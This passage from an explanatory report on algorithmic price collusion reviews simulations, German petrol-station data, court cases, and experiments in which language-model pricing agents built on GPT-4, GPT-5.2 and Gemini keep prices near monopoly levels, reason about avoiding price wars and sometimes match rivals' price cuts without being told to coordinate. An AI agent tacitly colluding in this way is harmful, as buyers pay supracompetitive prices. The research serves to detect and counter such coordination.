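The lower price, 1.47, earns more whatever the rival does. When both programs charge it, each revises its estimate of that price's profit every period, and the estimate falls towards 0.223. Each rarely revises its estimate for 1.93, because it rarely charges that price. If that old estimate is above 0.223, the program will eventually switch to 1.93. Its rival has been earning the same poor profit, so it is likely to switch at about the same time. Both then earn 0.338, and the higher price looks like a good choice. Sooner or later one of them tries 1.47 again, earns 0.368 and goes back to it. The other follows, and the cycle can begin again. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs' errors become correlated because the same joint choices produce both firms' profits.

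The mechanism depends on each program learning only about the price it charged. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes modified the programs to also calculate what every other price would have earned in each period and update those estimates. In the table above, such a program would find after every period that 1.47 was the better choice, so an outdated estimate could never lead it to charge 1.93. This change brought prices down to the competitive level when the programs were designed to maximize only immediate profit. Because their goal stayed the same, the result is strong evidence that missing information can cause high prices. It is weaker evidence about patient programs, for which immediate profit is only part of a price's value.

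### Seven standard learners

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven learning algorithms other than Q-learning. They used a harsher market in which two firms sell identical goods, the cheaper firm makes all 1,000 sales each period, and equal prices split the sales. Each unit costs 0.10, buyers pay at most 0.36, and firms choose from 21 prices. Every algorithm played every other algorithm and a copy of itself for ten million periods, with ten repetitions of each match. Prices up to 0.126 count as competitive, because when both firms charge 0.126, neither gains by cutting its price one step.

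Of the 21 match-ups without an algorithm called UCB, 20 became competitive. In the other, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learner, played a program that responds to a weighted average of its rival's recent prices, and the price stayed almost halfway between cost and the most that buyers will pay. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, scores each price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus if it has seldom been tried, and picks the price with the highest score. Five of its seven match-ups also became competitive, but when two UCB programs played each other, the price stayed near the maximum, at 0.93 on an index where 0 is cost and 1 is that maximum.

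The UCB pair was clearly failing to optimise. Each program earned about 120 a period, and the researchers' figures imply that it could have earned roughly 108 more by undercutting. This is probably because UCB has no deliberate randomness. Two copies that test the prices in the same order always charge the same price and split the market, so each earns more at higher prices and neither gets data on what happens when one firm is cheaper. UCB learns only from its own profits and has no rule for responding to a rival's price.

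What a learning algorithm guarantees helps to explain the other results. Regret measures how much more a program could have earned with hindsight. External regret compares its actual profit with the best single price charged in every period. Swap regret allows a finer comparison: for each price the program used, one may replace that price, wherever it occurred, with another. If pₜ is the program's price in period t, qₜ its rival's, and π its profit, then

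external regret = maxₚ Σₜ π(p, qₜ) − Σₜ π(pₜ, qₜ)

swap regret = max_φ Σₜ π(φ(pₜ), qₜ) − Σₜ π(pₜ, qₜ)

where φ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each price. A program has no regret of either kind if that regret, averaged over all periods, shrinks to zero.

The difference matters when two firms' prices move together. Suppose both charge 0.36 in a quarter of the periods, 0.23 in another quarter and 0.165 in the remaining half, always matching each other. The average price is then halfway between cost and the ceiling. If one firm had behaved differently while its rival's prices stayed the same, it would have earned the following:

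| Conduct of one firm | Average profit per period |
|---|---|
| Matches its rival, as before | 65 |
| Always charges 0.347 | 61.75 |
| Always charges 0.217 | 58.5 |
| Always charges 0.152 | 52 |
| Charges 0.347 whenever it used to charge 0.36 | 94.25 |

No single price beats matching, so the firm has no external regret, and a program with only that guarantee could go on like this indefinitely. But the firm's swap regret is large, as the last row shows. A program with no swap regret would have to stop charging 0.36 in those periods. The same argument then applies to 0.23, which is now the highest price, and so on until the firms are within a step or two of cost. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Maiti, Liu and colleagues that, in the long run, two learners without swap regret can each earn at most one grid step of margin on the whole market.

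Algorithms with only the weaker guarantee can reach high prices, but they don't always do so. Exp3, one of the seven algorithms, guarantees only vanishing external regret, and it still ended at competitive prices against a copy of itself. How an algorithm updates therefore matters as well as its provable guarantees.

The round robin doesn't overturn the results on Q-learning, because it included no Q-learner and its goods were identical. It also gives little indication of how long buyers would have to wait for competitive prices. Two programs that used the rival's posted price to calculate the profit from every other price they could have charged became competitive within 10,000 periods, or about 14 months if firms reprice hourly. Programs that learned only from their own results needed a median of 600,000 periods, or 68 years at the same rate. Slow learning also weakens the original experiment,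 since hardly any market would stay unchanged for the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed.

### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues assume that prices above the Nash level come either from a reward-punishment scheme or from a failure to optimise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows a third possibility. One firm adopts any learning algorithm with no external regret, and the other, knowing this, chooses its pricing to earn as much as it can against that algorithm. Prices end up well above the competitive level, even if the second firm can only draw its prices from a fixed distribution, regardless of what its rival charges.

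Bichler and colleagues' market shows why. Suppose the second firm picks one of the 21 prices at random each period. The learner will find that its best reply is 0.23, because a higher price loses too many sales and a lower one gives up too much margin. It earns 65 a period, the random firm earns about 31, and buyers pay about 0.196 on average. If the second firm always charged a price near cost, the learner would lower its price too, and both would earn almost nothing. The second firm can earn much more than it does by picking uniformly. If prices could vary continuously, its most profitable distribution would bring the average price to nearly three quarters of the way from cost to the ceiling, and each firm would earn about 37 percent of the monopoly profit.

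Neither firm is making an obvious mistake, since the learner does as well as any fixed price would allow and the other firm has chosen the best price distribution it can. The second firm is not punishing its rival either, because it would post the same prices whatever the rival did. The learner would lower its price if the other firm did, which one could call a threat, but every competitor does that when a lower price is more profitable. The result also shows a limit of the proof about swap regret. Two learners without swap regret will compete, but one such learner will not bring prices down if the other firm commits to high and variable prices.

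This creates a problem for Harrington's definition, which requires rewards and punishments. A ban on retaliatory pricing rules would not cover this pair. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition, and some writers already use a wider one. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), for instance, applies the term to any learned price above the Nash level. But that also covers two UCB programs that are stuck, so the term would no longer indicate why prices are high. It seems better to keep the narrower meaning of collusion and to treat a supracompetitive price as a harm in its own right.

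### Harm without coordination

Programs that merely fail to compete can still be a cause for concern. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly dismiss algorithms that grossly fail to optimise. But the owner of a UCB program sees a profit of about 120 a period, at least nine times what it would earn at competitive prices, and the forgone profit doesn't appear in the accounts. The owner has reason to change programs only if somebody works out how much undercutting would earn, or if a rival adopts a better program. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, one type of language-model agent took more than 70 percent of the profit from several of these learners by undercutting them.

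Harm of this kind is a multi-agent failure, since either program might price competitively with a different partner. It doesn't show that the programs have learned a general tendency to cooperate against outsiders, which they would carry over to new partners. The exchange of partners suggests the opposite for Q-learners, at least until they have had time to learn again. An inspector who searched each program for a rule of retaliation might find nothing and approve a pair that overcharges every buyer. Testing the programs together and measuring the prices they reach would be more useful. The remedies also differ, because a threat of fines can't deter a program that has no plan to collude. Giving it better information about the prices it didn't charge may lead it to compete.

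Better learning does not reliably prevent collusive prices, however. A review called *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a test in which DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, exploited an ordinary Q-learner instead of colluding with it. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that algorithms more advanced than Q-learning reached collusive prices much faster in some runs. Each program's strategy in those runs was a best response to the other's, so the programs had not failed to learn. Some learning programs can therefore coordinate in the economists' sense, even though mistakes probably explain much of the high price in the best-known example.

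## Has unintended coordination been found in real markets?

Researchers who study real sellers often have little more than a record of prices, whereas an experimenter running a simulation knows what each program was told to do and can force one to undercut the other. The most detailed field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after stations apparently adopted pricing software, but only if all the local rivals did so. This pattern suggests that the software changed how rivals competed, but does not establish that the software learned to do this without anyone intending it. The best-known court cases concern agreements between people, or software and data that people chose to share.

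### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a federal office, and websites and apps publish the prices almost immediately. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study the arrival of AI pricing software around 2017. No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from the prices.

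In a draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for sudden changes in three measures: how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how long it took to respond to a nearby rival. For each measure, they tested many weeks and chose as the turning point the one with the clearest difference between before and after. They counted a station as having adopted pricing software if the turning points for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. This identified 3,323 of about 16,000 stations, and more than half of the changes came in the spring or summer of 2017, when a trade magazine reported that such software had become available. In a summary of the later version, Clark and Ershov (2023) list four measures, including the response to crude oil prices and local weather but not the size of price changes, and again identify about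 a fifth of stations as adopters.

The method can mistake some other change for new software. Stations with a turning point in how often they changed prices went from about six changes a day to nine, which fits automation. But at stations where response times shifted, the average response time fell only from 64 minutes to 54, and a program could respond much faster than that.

Adopters may also differ from other stations. A well-run station might buy the software and also earn more, while a struggling one might buy it because its margins are falling. A direct comparison found almost no effect of adoption on margins. To account for such differences, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had already adopted. They reasoned that a brand's head office helps its stations adopt new technology for reasons unrelated to any one station's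 local market. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised the average margin over the wholesale price by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9 percent. The estimate would be wrong if brands had changed their pricing policy in other ways while introducing the software, because it would include the effects of both changes.

The effect depended on local competition. In the table, a market is a postcode area. The true change probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

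| Market | Who adopted | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One station | That station | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| Two or more stations | The station measured | +0.9 | 0.2 |
| Two stations | One of the two | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two stations | Both | +3.2 | 1.2 |

The estimate for stations without a local rival is too imprecise to show that they gained less than the others. The last row is stronger evidence, with average margins rising by 38 percent when both stations adopted. But only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters, and the standard error allows for an increase of about 10 to 65 percent. The estimate also changed between versions of the research. A working paper by Assad gave 28 percent. For markets with two or three stations, Clark and Ershov give almost 40 percent, while the notice for a talk by Ershov, from MSI (2024), gives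 30 percent. The published paper still finds that margins in these markets rose only if every station adopted.

### Why all the local rivals had to adopt

The results suggest that the software changed how stations responded to each other. If it had mainly helped them forecast demand or follow wholesale prices, a station should have gained from it whatever its rival did. A station that alone has fast software can match its rival's price cuts within minutes, but it can also cut its own price and take customers until the rival notices. When both have the software, neither can win customers for long by cutting its price. The pattern also fits experiments in which prices depended on whether the competing programs were alike.

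Assad and colleagues found changes in behavior that fit this explanation. After both stations adopted the software, a station became about 18 percentage points more likely to answer its rival's price cut with its own within five minutes, but there was no such rise in responses to price increases. In markets without the software, the station that was usually more expensive undercut its rival on about one day in ten, but this almost disappeared after both stations adopted it.

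Adopters appear to respond faster partly because a shorter response time was one of the signs used to identify them. The difference between price cuts and increases wasn't used to identify them, so it is better evidence. This pattern resembles a reward-punishment strategy, although matching a rival's price is a mild punishment.

Margins also rose slowly. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations adopted the programs, 1.2 cents higher in the next six months, and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Only the last estimate is clearly different from zero. Assad and colleagues argue that programs that simply failed to compete would have produced high margins from the start, whereas programs that learned to collude would need time to raise them.

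The delay doesn't show that the software learned to collude, because some other failures to compete also take time to appear. The spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described, for example, starts only after the programs have charged low prices for a while. A manager who gradually learned that a rival would follow higher prices, and adjusted the software's settings accordingly, could produce the same delay. A year is also far shorter than the learning time in the best-known simulations. If each price change counts as one period, a station that changes its price nine times a day would need more than 250 years to complete the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners typically took. If the petrol software did learn to collude, it must have learned in some other way, perhaps from historical data.

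### Who or what was coordinating?

Assad and colleagues did not observe which program any station used, or whether rivals used the same one. It is also unclear which companies supplied the software. The trade magazine reported that software from a Danish company, a2i Systems, was available in Germany, and the economist Harrington (2024) writes that German stations adopted it widely. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

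If two stations used the same supplier, its software might have combined their private data or set both prices, which is different from two separate programs learning to respond to each other. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities survey petrol stations to find out which software they use. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any software company or petrol brand named in the study.

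It is also unclear whether the software could learn a collusive strategy. According to a2i's published description, a neural network learns to predict outcomes from prices, sales, traffic and other data, and the program then sets prices to meet the station's goal. The description does not mention the program deliberately experimenting with prices, as a Q-learner does. Assad and colleagues think the system looks closer to passive learning from past responses. If the program learned only in this way and chose the best price for the current period, it could not reach a collusive equilibrium, but it might if it planned a series of prices.

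The stations' owners may already have wanted less competition. Suppliers advertised that their software could help avoid price wars, and one supplier said that 80 to 90 percent of owners kept its default operation. An owner might have bought such a program hoping for higher prices without ever speaking to a rival. The designer might also have written a rule to match every price cut. Higher margins would then result from a human decision, and the program would not have needed to discover the strategy itself.

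Shell introduced a rule of this kind in 2015, promising loyalty-card holders that its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Two studies found that average petrol prices rose soon afterwards. Assad and colleagues obtained similar results when they removed markets with Shell stations, so the promise does not explain their findings. But Shell's case shows that a matching rule designed by people can also raise prices.

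Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, explain how pricing rules that respond to rivals can raise prices without collusion. They studied high-frequency price data from online retailers, some of which changed prices more often than others and responded automatically to rivals. In their model, each firm chooses a rule that sets its price based on its rivals' prices. A rival that expects a quick response has less reason to cut its price, so simple rules can raise prices even when each firm chooses its rule competitively.

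Assad and colleagues tested one prediction of this model, that prices should be highest when one firm has much better technology than the other. They found no price increase when only one station adopted the software, which counts against this version of the explanation for petrol. The result does not rule out the simpler possibility that both stations' software had a fixed rule to match price cuts.

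The petrol study therefore provides fairly good evidence of tacit coordination between stations, but much weaker evidence that the coordination was unintended. Investigators cannot tell from ordinary market records whether a program learned to match price cuts or its designer told it to. To find out, they would need the program, its settings and the instructions its users gave it.

### Price-fixing cases

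Court cases can provide some of this missing information, because lawyers can demand internal documents and question the people involved. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters through Amazon, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers. The sellers had already agreed to collude when they used pricing software to carry out their agreement, and Topkins wrote code for it. The case therefore gives no evidence about what pricing programs do when nobody has told them to coordinate.

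RealPage supplies competing landlords with the same software, which recommends rents to them. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against the company in 2022 and 2023, in which tenants and other plaintiffs claimed that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. In November 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a proposed settlement that would stop RealPage from using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents.

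Casino-hotels in Atlantic City face similar allegations. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, hotel guests claim that the hotels sent private data on prices and occupancy to a program called Rainmaker. The program allegedly processed each hotel's data along with its competitors' and recommended room rates. The guests say the hotels used to keep rooms cheap to attract gamblers, and that Rainmaker's users now charge its recommended rate 90 percent of the time. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal of their complaint. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not establish that the allegations are true.

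The dispute is over whether there was an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, does not prohibit rivals from independently charging similar prices. Plaintiffs need evidence of a common plan, such as conduct that would have been against each firm's interests if it had acted alone. The trial court found that the guests had not sufficiently alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the two courts also read the complaint differently. The trial court saw no claim that the hotels' private data had been pooled, while the Third Circuit thought the guests had described the data as being processed together.

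According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first federal appeals ruling to allow a claim of algorithmic price fixing to survive a motion to dismiss. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a complaint about hotels in Las Vegas. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) adds that several trial courts had also dismissed such claims. The courts disagree about when using shared software can amount to an agreement between its users. Harrington proposes a related test, which is whether firms coordinated their decisions to adopt the same outside supplier's algorithm.

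None of these cases contains a finding that independent algorithms learned to collude, but US law makes such a finding unlikely even if such collusion happens. If two programs learned to keep prices high by watching public prices, their owners would have made no agreement, so a Section 1 claim would probably fail without the court having to decide what the programs had learned. The lack of a finding is therefore weak evidence that such collusion is rare.

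### Detecting language-model pricing

Coordination among language-model agents could be harder to detect than coordination among the German stations. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. The German study overcame this because it had unusually detailed price records for a standard product, and the software arrived at a roughly known time. A shop that already uses automated pricing could switch to a language model and still change prices just as often, so the price records might show no visible break. If the shop then changed the model or its instructions every few months, researchers would struggle to connect a gradual rise in margins to any one version.

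Even a clear price increase might not result from coordination, because costs might have risen or the agent might have become better at identifying customers who would pay more. Without a known demand formula, researchers also have to estimate demand and costs before they can judge whether a price is above the competitive level.

Company records would help more than prices alone. An authority could ask which model a seller used and what instructions and information it received, then run the same agent in a simulated market. Clark and Ershov suggest such tests for pricing algorithms in general, to identify programs that punish rivals' price cuts. A test of a language-model agent would need to use the seller's exact instructions, because Fish and colleagues found that prices were sensitive to the wording.

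## Do language-model agents keep prices high without being told to?

Some do, but the prices they reach depend on the model, the wording of its instructions and how market information is presented to it. Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment with GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, and repeated part of it with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Agents built on either model charged well above the Nash price. Agents built on some other models have stayed close to that price under the same instructions. Most of the agents that researchers have tested directly for punishment do not punish a rival's price cut.

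### Two ways to ask for profit

The two firms in the main experiment sell in the market that Calvano and colleagues used for their Q-learners, where the Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each run lasts 300 periods. In every period, each firm's GPT-4 agent reads the firm's cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and the last 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It doesn't receive the demand formula. The agent writes down its observations, rewrites a file of plans and a file of insights that go into its next prompt, and then sets a price.

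GPT-4 was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor. It found that price in all 12 runs when it kept both files, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters wiped them after every period.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both instruct the agent to put the user's long-run profit first and to try many different pricing strategies. The profitability prompt adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt permits risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". A shop owner could write either prompt without thinking about competitors' profits.

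Each prompt had 21 runs, and both firms in a run used the same prompt. Over the last 50 periods, the undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit-based collusion index of about 0.55. The profitability prompt led to clearly higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level.

To test whether the undercutting prompt gave agents a fact they lacked, Fish and colleagues asked new agents with each prompt whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more. All 20 answers were yes under both prompts, so the extra words only drew attention to something the model could already state.

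The gap between the prompts also appeared when demand varied at random. A third prompt, based on the undercutting one, said that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Fish and colleagues expected this to lower prices if the agents were rational, but the average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as before. Keppo and colleagues found that patient agents charged more. The two results may still be consistent, because the new prompt didn't say how strongly to prefer early profit. In a two-firm market, holding the monopoly price can be profitable at any discount factor above about 0.40, so a mild preference for early profit would give a rational agent no reason to cut its price.

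The prompt's wording also affected bids in auctions. In another of the team's experiments, two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth v to each of them, and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to v. When the prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below v and earned 0.115v on average. They earned only 0.006v when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

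### Other models, same instructions

Two later papers gave the same prompts to other models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and two of OpenAI's open models, in shorter runs. The table compares some of their results with those of Fish and colleagues, who ran the GPT-4 tests and the larger of the two GPT-5.2 tests.

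| Model | Prompt | Runs | Prices at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Profitability | 21 | Well above Nash, sometimes above monopoly |
| GPT-4 | Undercutting | 21 | 1.69 on average |
| GPT-5.2 | Profitability | 21 | 1.79 on average |
| GPT-5.2 | Profitability | 8 | Close to monopoly in 2 runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Profitability | 21 | Above Nash in 76 percent of runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Undercutting | 21 | Above Nash in 29 percent of runs, with an average below Nash |

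The difference between the prompts is a more robust finding than the level of prices. DeepSeek's average price under the undercutting prompt was below the Nash price, so an instruction to maximise profit doesn't always produce high prices. The open models in Tran and Yu's tests also set prices near the Nash price.

GPT-5.2 is harder to characterise because its runs differed so much. In the larger test, its average profit gives a collusion index of about 0.43, lower than GPT-4's under the undercutting prompt, even though its average price was higher. Of the eight runs in the smaller test, two were close to the monopoly price, one settled above it, two settled low, and one had unequal prices. Prices were still falling in the other two when they ended after 100 periods. Average profit across the eight runs was 1.14 times the Nash profit, a difference that could be due to chance.

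A model's general inclination to cooperate may explain part of the variation. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated more in simple games than an agent pursuing its own payoff would. In a two-firm pricing game, it charged nearly the monopoly price under prompts that implicitly encouraged collusion, and slightly more than the Nash price under prompts that stressed competition. After further training on examples of self-interested play in the simple games, the model charged the Nash price under the competitive prompts.

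### Dividing a market without messages

Rivals can also avoid competition by selling different things. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language-model agents ran firms in a repeated Cournot market with several products. The agents sought profit and kept a memory between rounds, but they couldn't message each other. They still came to divide the market, with firms specialising in different products.

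An example shows why dividing a market can be profitable. Suppose two firms can each make two products at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity of it on sale. If the firms compete in both products, each firm makes 30 units of each, the price is 40, and each firm earns 1,800. If each firm gives up a different product, it makes 45 units of the other, charges 55, and earns 2,025. Either firm could then earn about 506 more by also selling its rival's product, as long as the rival kept making 45 units. Firms that divide a market therefore have an incentive to cheat, just as firms that keep prices high do.

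Firms may find it easier to divide products between them without messages, however, because a firm only has to notice that its rival has left a product, and the two don't need to agree on a number. This division can also be harder to recognise as coordination. A firm that makes one product more cheaply would tend to specialise in it under ordinary competition, so only specialisation beyond what costs explain is evidence of coordination.

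### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues tested identical language-model agents in the winner-takes-all market where most standard learning algorithms had ended up competing. The cost was 0.10 per unit and the maximum price was 0.36. All the agents in this comparison used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers deployed in two ways.

The history agent works much like the GPT-4 agents. It sees a period-by-period record that includes its rival's prices, and it names one price each period. The summary agent receives a table of the prices it has charged, with the average sales and profit at each, and never sees its rival's prices. Every 25 periods it gives a probability for each of 21 prices, and a program draws the agent's prices from those probabilities.

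When two history agents faced each other, buyers kept only 15 percent of the available surplus, which implies an average market price of about 0.32. When two summary agents faced each other, prices fell quickly and buyers kept 95 percent. The summary agents had a neutral prompt, but wording alone doesn't explain the difference, because a version that used the profitability prompt and chose every 50 periods also became competitive.

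The history agents played for only 300 periods, while the standard algorithms played for ten million. Many of those algorithms would also have been charging high prices after 300 periods, so the experiment doesn't show that the history agents' prices would stay high for longer. The summary agents reached competitive prices within 2,000 periods, much sooner than most algorithms that learn only from their own profits.

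To find out which part of the deployment mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the market with Nash and monopoly prices of 1.47 and 1.93 and changed the history agent step by step. Asking it for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the record with a summary, cut the price index roughly in half, and doing both lowered it further. With all the changes combined, including having the agent decide only every 50 periods, the index fell to 0.13. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, but the information the agent received clearly mattered more than the format of its answer.

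The winner-takes-all market suggests why. Two firms that both charge 0.36 earn 130 each per period. If one cuts its price to 0.347, it makes every sale and earns 247. A summary of that firm's own results therefore makes 0.347 look almost twice as profitable as 0.36. A period-by-period record with both firms' prices can also show the rival cutting its price in the next period, which makes the first cut look much less attractive.

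Bichler and colleagues could imitate the summary agent with a simple search rule. Leaving out a term whose fitted weight was close to zero, the rule gives each of the 21 prices a score:

score of price k = vₖ − β × max(k − m, 0)

Here vₖ is the recent profit at price k, m is the price the agent has recently charged most often, and β is a penalty for each step above m. The rule shifts probability towards prices with high scores but keeps much of the previous probabilities. Since only prices above m carry a penalty, the agent's price drifts down unless a higher price has recently earned clearly more. On average, the rule came within 0.02 of the summary agent's final price without representing the rival.

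The agents' notes fit this account. When agents had raw records and could see rival prices, they discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes, in terms such as avoiding price wars or holding a high price for it to follow. When they had summaries and could not see rival prices, they did so in only 3 to 6 percent. High prices also occurred with a model other than Gemini. In a single run with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, two history agents kept undercutting a high price and then restoring it, and the market price averaged 0.29 over the last 100 periods.

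### Talk of price wars

Fish and colleagues tested whether such notes affect prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans their GPT-4 agents wrote in the main experiment, only 239 mention a price war, and nearly all of those are about avoiding one. About 60 percent of the 239 come from agents given the profitability prompt, and these agents also charged the higher prices.

This is only a correlation, so the team went back to early periods of finished runs. They deleted the agent's insights, replaced its plans with a sentence warning, for example, that sharp price drops could start a price war, and let GPT-4 choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. In another 4,032 trials, they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, and prices fell by 0.038. They deleted the insights in both sets of trials, so the deletion can't explain why prices moved in opposite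 directions.

So the plans influence prices, whatever they reveal about an agent's intentions. But the effect is less than a tenth of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices, and hardly any of the original plans mention a price war. Concern about price wars seems to be one reason for the high prices, but probably a minor one unless it also affects agents that don't write about it. There is some evidence that it does. The warnings raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt but only 0.020 under the profitability prompt, perhaps because agents given the profitability prompt were already cautious.

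### Do the agents punish price cuts?

An agent can avoid price cuts for fear of retaliation even if its rival would never retaliate. Fish and colleagues looked for actual retaliation by estimating how each agent's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous period. Under the profitability prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price tended to be about 0.01 lower. If the rival's price stayed down, the reduction would grow to about 0.02. Under the undercutting prompt, the initial reduction was only about 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with a reward-punishment strategy.

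However, a firm with no interest in punishment would also lower its price when a rival does, because the rival's cut lowers the price that maximises the firm's own profit in that period. Tran and Yu calculate that such a firm would match 29 to 44 percent of a price cut, more than the GPT-4 agents appear to have done. They also gave the open model gpt-oss-20b a version of the task in which only the current period counted, which removed any reason to punish a rival. Its prices still showed the kind of dependence that Fish and colleagues had found.

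Tran and Yu's own test is closer to the forced price cut that Calvano and colleagues used. They copy a running market and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period. The original and the copy use the same random draws, so any later difference should come from the cut, apart from some noise in models run through OpenAI's servers. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original.

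The test detected punishment in a model instructed to punish, which answered a price cut with one 1.72 times as large, and in Q-learners, which answered with one 1.3 times as large. Of nine language models without such instructions, only GPT-5.2 passed the test. It matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have followed only 37 percent of it, but Tran and Yu could not establish whether this response made the cut unprofitable. They also did not test GPT-4, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4 agents in the original experiment would have punished a large cut.

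Some of the other models' high prices seem to have little to do with rivals. Changing the currency unit shouldn't affect a firm's strategy, but it changed most of the open models' prices relative to the Nash and monopoly prices. Qwen3-8B's prices, for example, were far above the monopoly price in one unit and almost exactly at it when all amounts were ten times as large. Apparently the numbers in the prompt influenced the model.

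Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards choices that earned more, to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. When it played against copies of itself, the model learned to ignore its rival and charge about half a unit more than cost, which is close to the Nash price. It learned to keep prices high against a program that copied the model's last price, and to match price cuts against a program that frequently undercut it.

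The last two kinds of training could lead to identical prices. When the researchers paired each trained model with its own copy, both pairs charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned about one and a half times the Nash profit, so an observer could not have distinguished the pairs by their prices and profits. Only the models that had learned to match price cuts could punish a cut. The models in the other pair had learned to expect retaliation for a cut, but neither would retaliate, so a 10 percent cut was profitable.

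Even the matching pair punished price cuts only weakly, which the demand formula explains. In the table, one firm cuts its price from 2.00 for one period and then restores it, while the other copies the cut one period later.

| Price after the cut | Gain in that period | Loss in the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 0.051 | 0.047 |
| 1.80 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| 1.60 | 0.094 | 0.190 |

A small price cut is profitable even though the rival copies it, and a 10 percent cut comes close to breaking even. This agrees with Tran and Yu's tests, in which cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable and cuts of 20 percent lost money. Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced pairs that kept prices high and made a 10 percent cut unprofitable.

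Most of these high prices wouldn't count as collusion under Harrington's definition, which requires a reward-punishment strategy. They may also be easier to disrupt. If agents avoid price cuts only because they wrongly expect rivals to respond, a firm that tries a cut will profit from it. But two identical agents may never try one, in which case their customers will keep paying the higher price.

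### How language-model agents differ from Q-learners

The most obvious difference is speed. With hourly price changes, a 300-period language-model run would take less than two weeks, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would typically need 97 years to settle. A firm could train a Q-learner in a simulation first, but would need a good model of its market and rivals. Fish and colleagues argue that the long, costly training and the risk of exploitation by competitors have discouraged firms from using such algorithms.

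Q-learners learn slowly, but because they try every price, they can discover strategies that a language model rarely attempts. Tran and Yu's undercutting rival would stop cutting prices if the other firm responded with a severe price war, which would have been more profitable than matching the rival's cuts. Qwen3-0.6B tried such a war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses per training run, and learned to use it only when the researchers forced it to practise. Q-learners learned it in 49 of 50 runs, though with thirty times as much experience.

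Extra information made Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's short-sighted Q-learners compete, but economic knowledge doesn't necessarily do the same for language-model agents. The GPT-4 agents kept prices high even though they could already state that a lower price sells more. In Bichler and colleagues' tests of identical agents, giving the model less information about its rival lowered prices, but the same change doesn't reliably do so when the agents differ.

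## What changes when the agents can talk to each other?

A message channel makes explicit collusion possible. Agents that can't communicate have to settle on one of many possible high prices without discussing it, and an agent that raises its price first loses sales while it waits for the others to follow. With messages, an agent can propose a price and ask the others to agree before any of them raises its own. But messages don't change what an agent earns by undercutting, and no court will enforce a promise to keep prices high. In theory, then, communication should help agents reach a high price more than it helps them maintain one.

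### Sellers in a double auction

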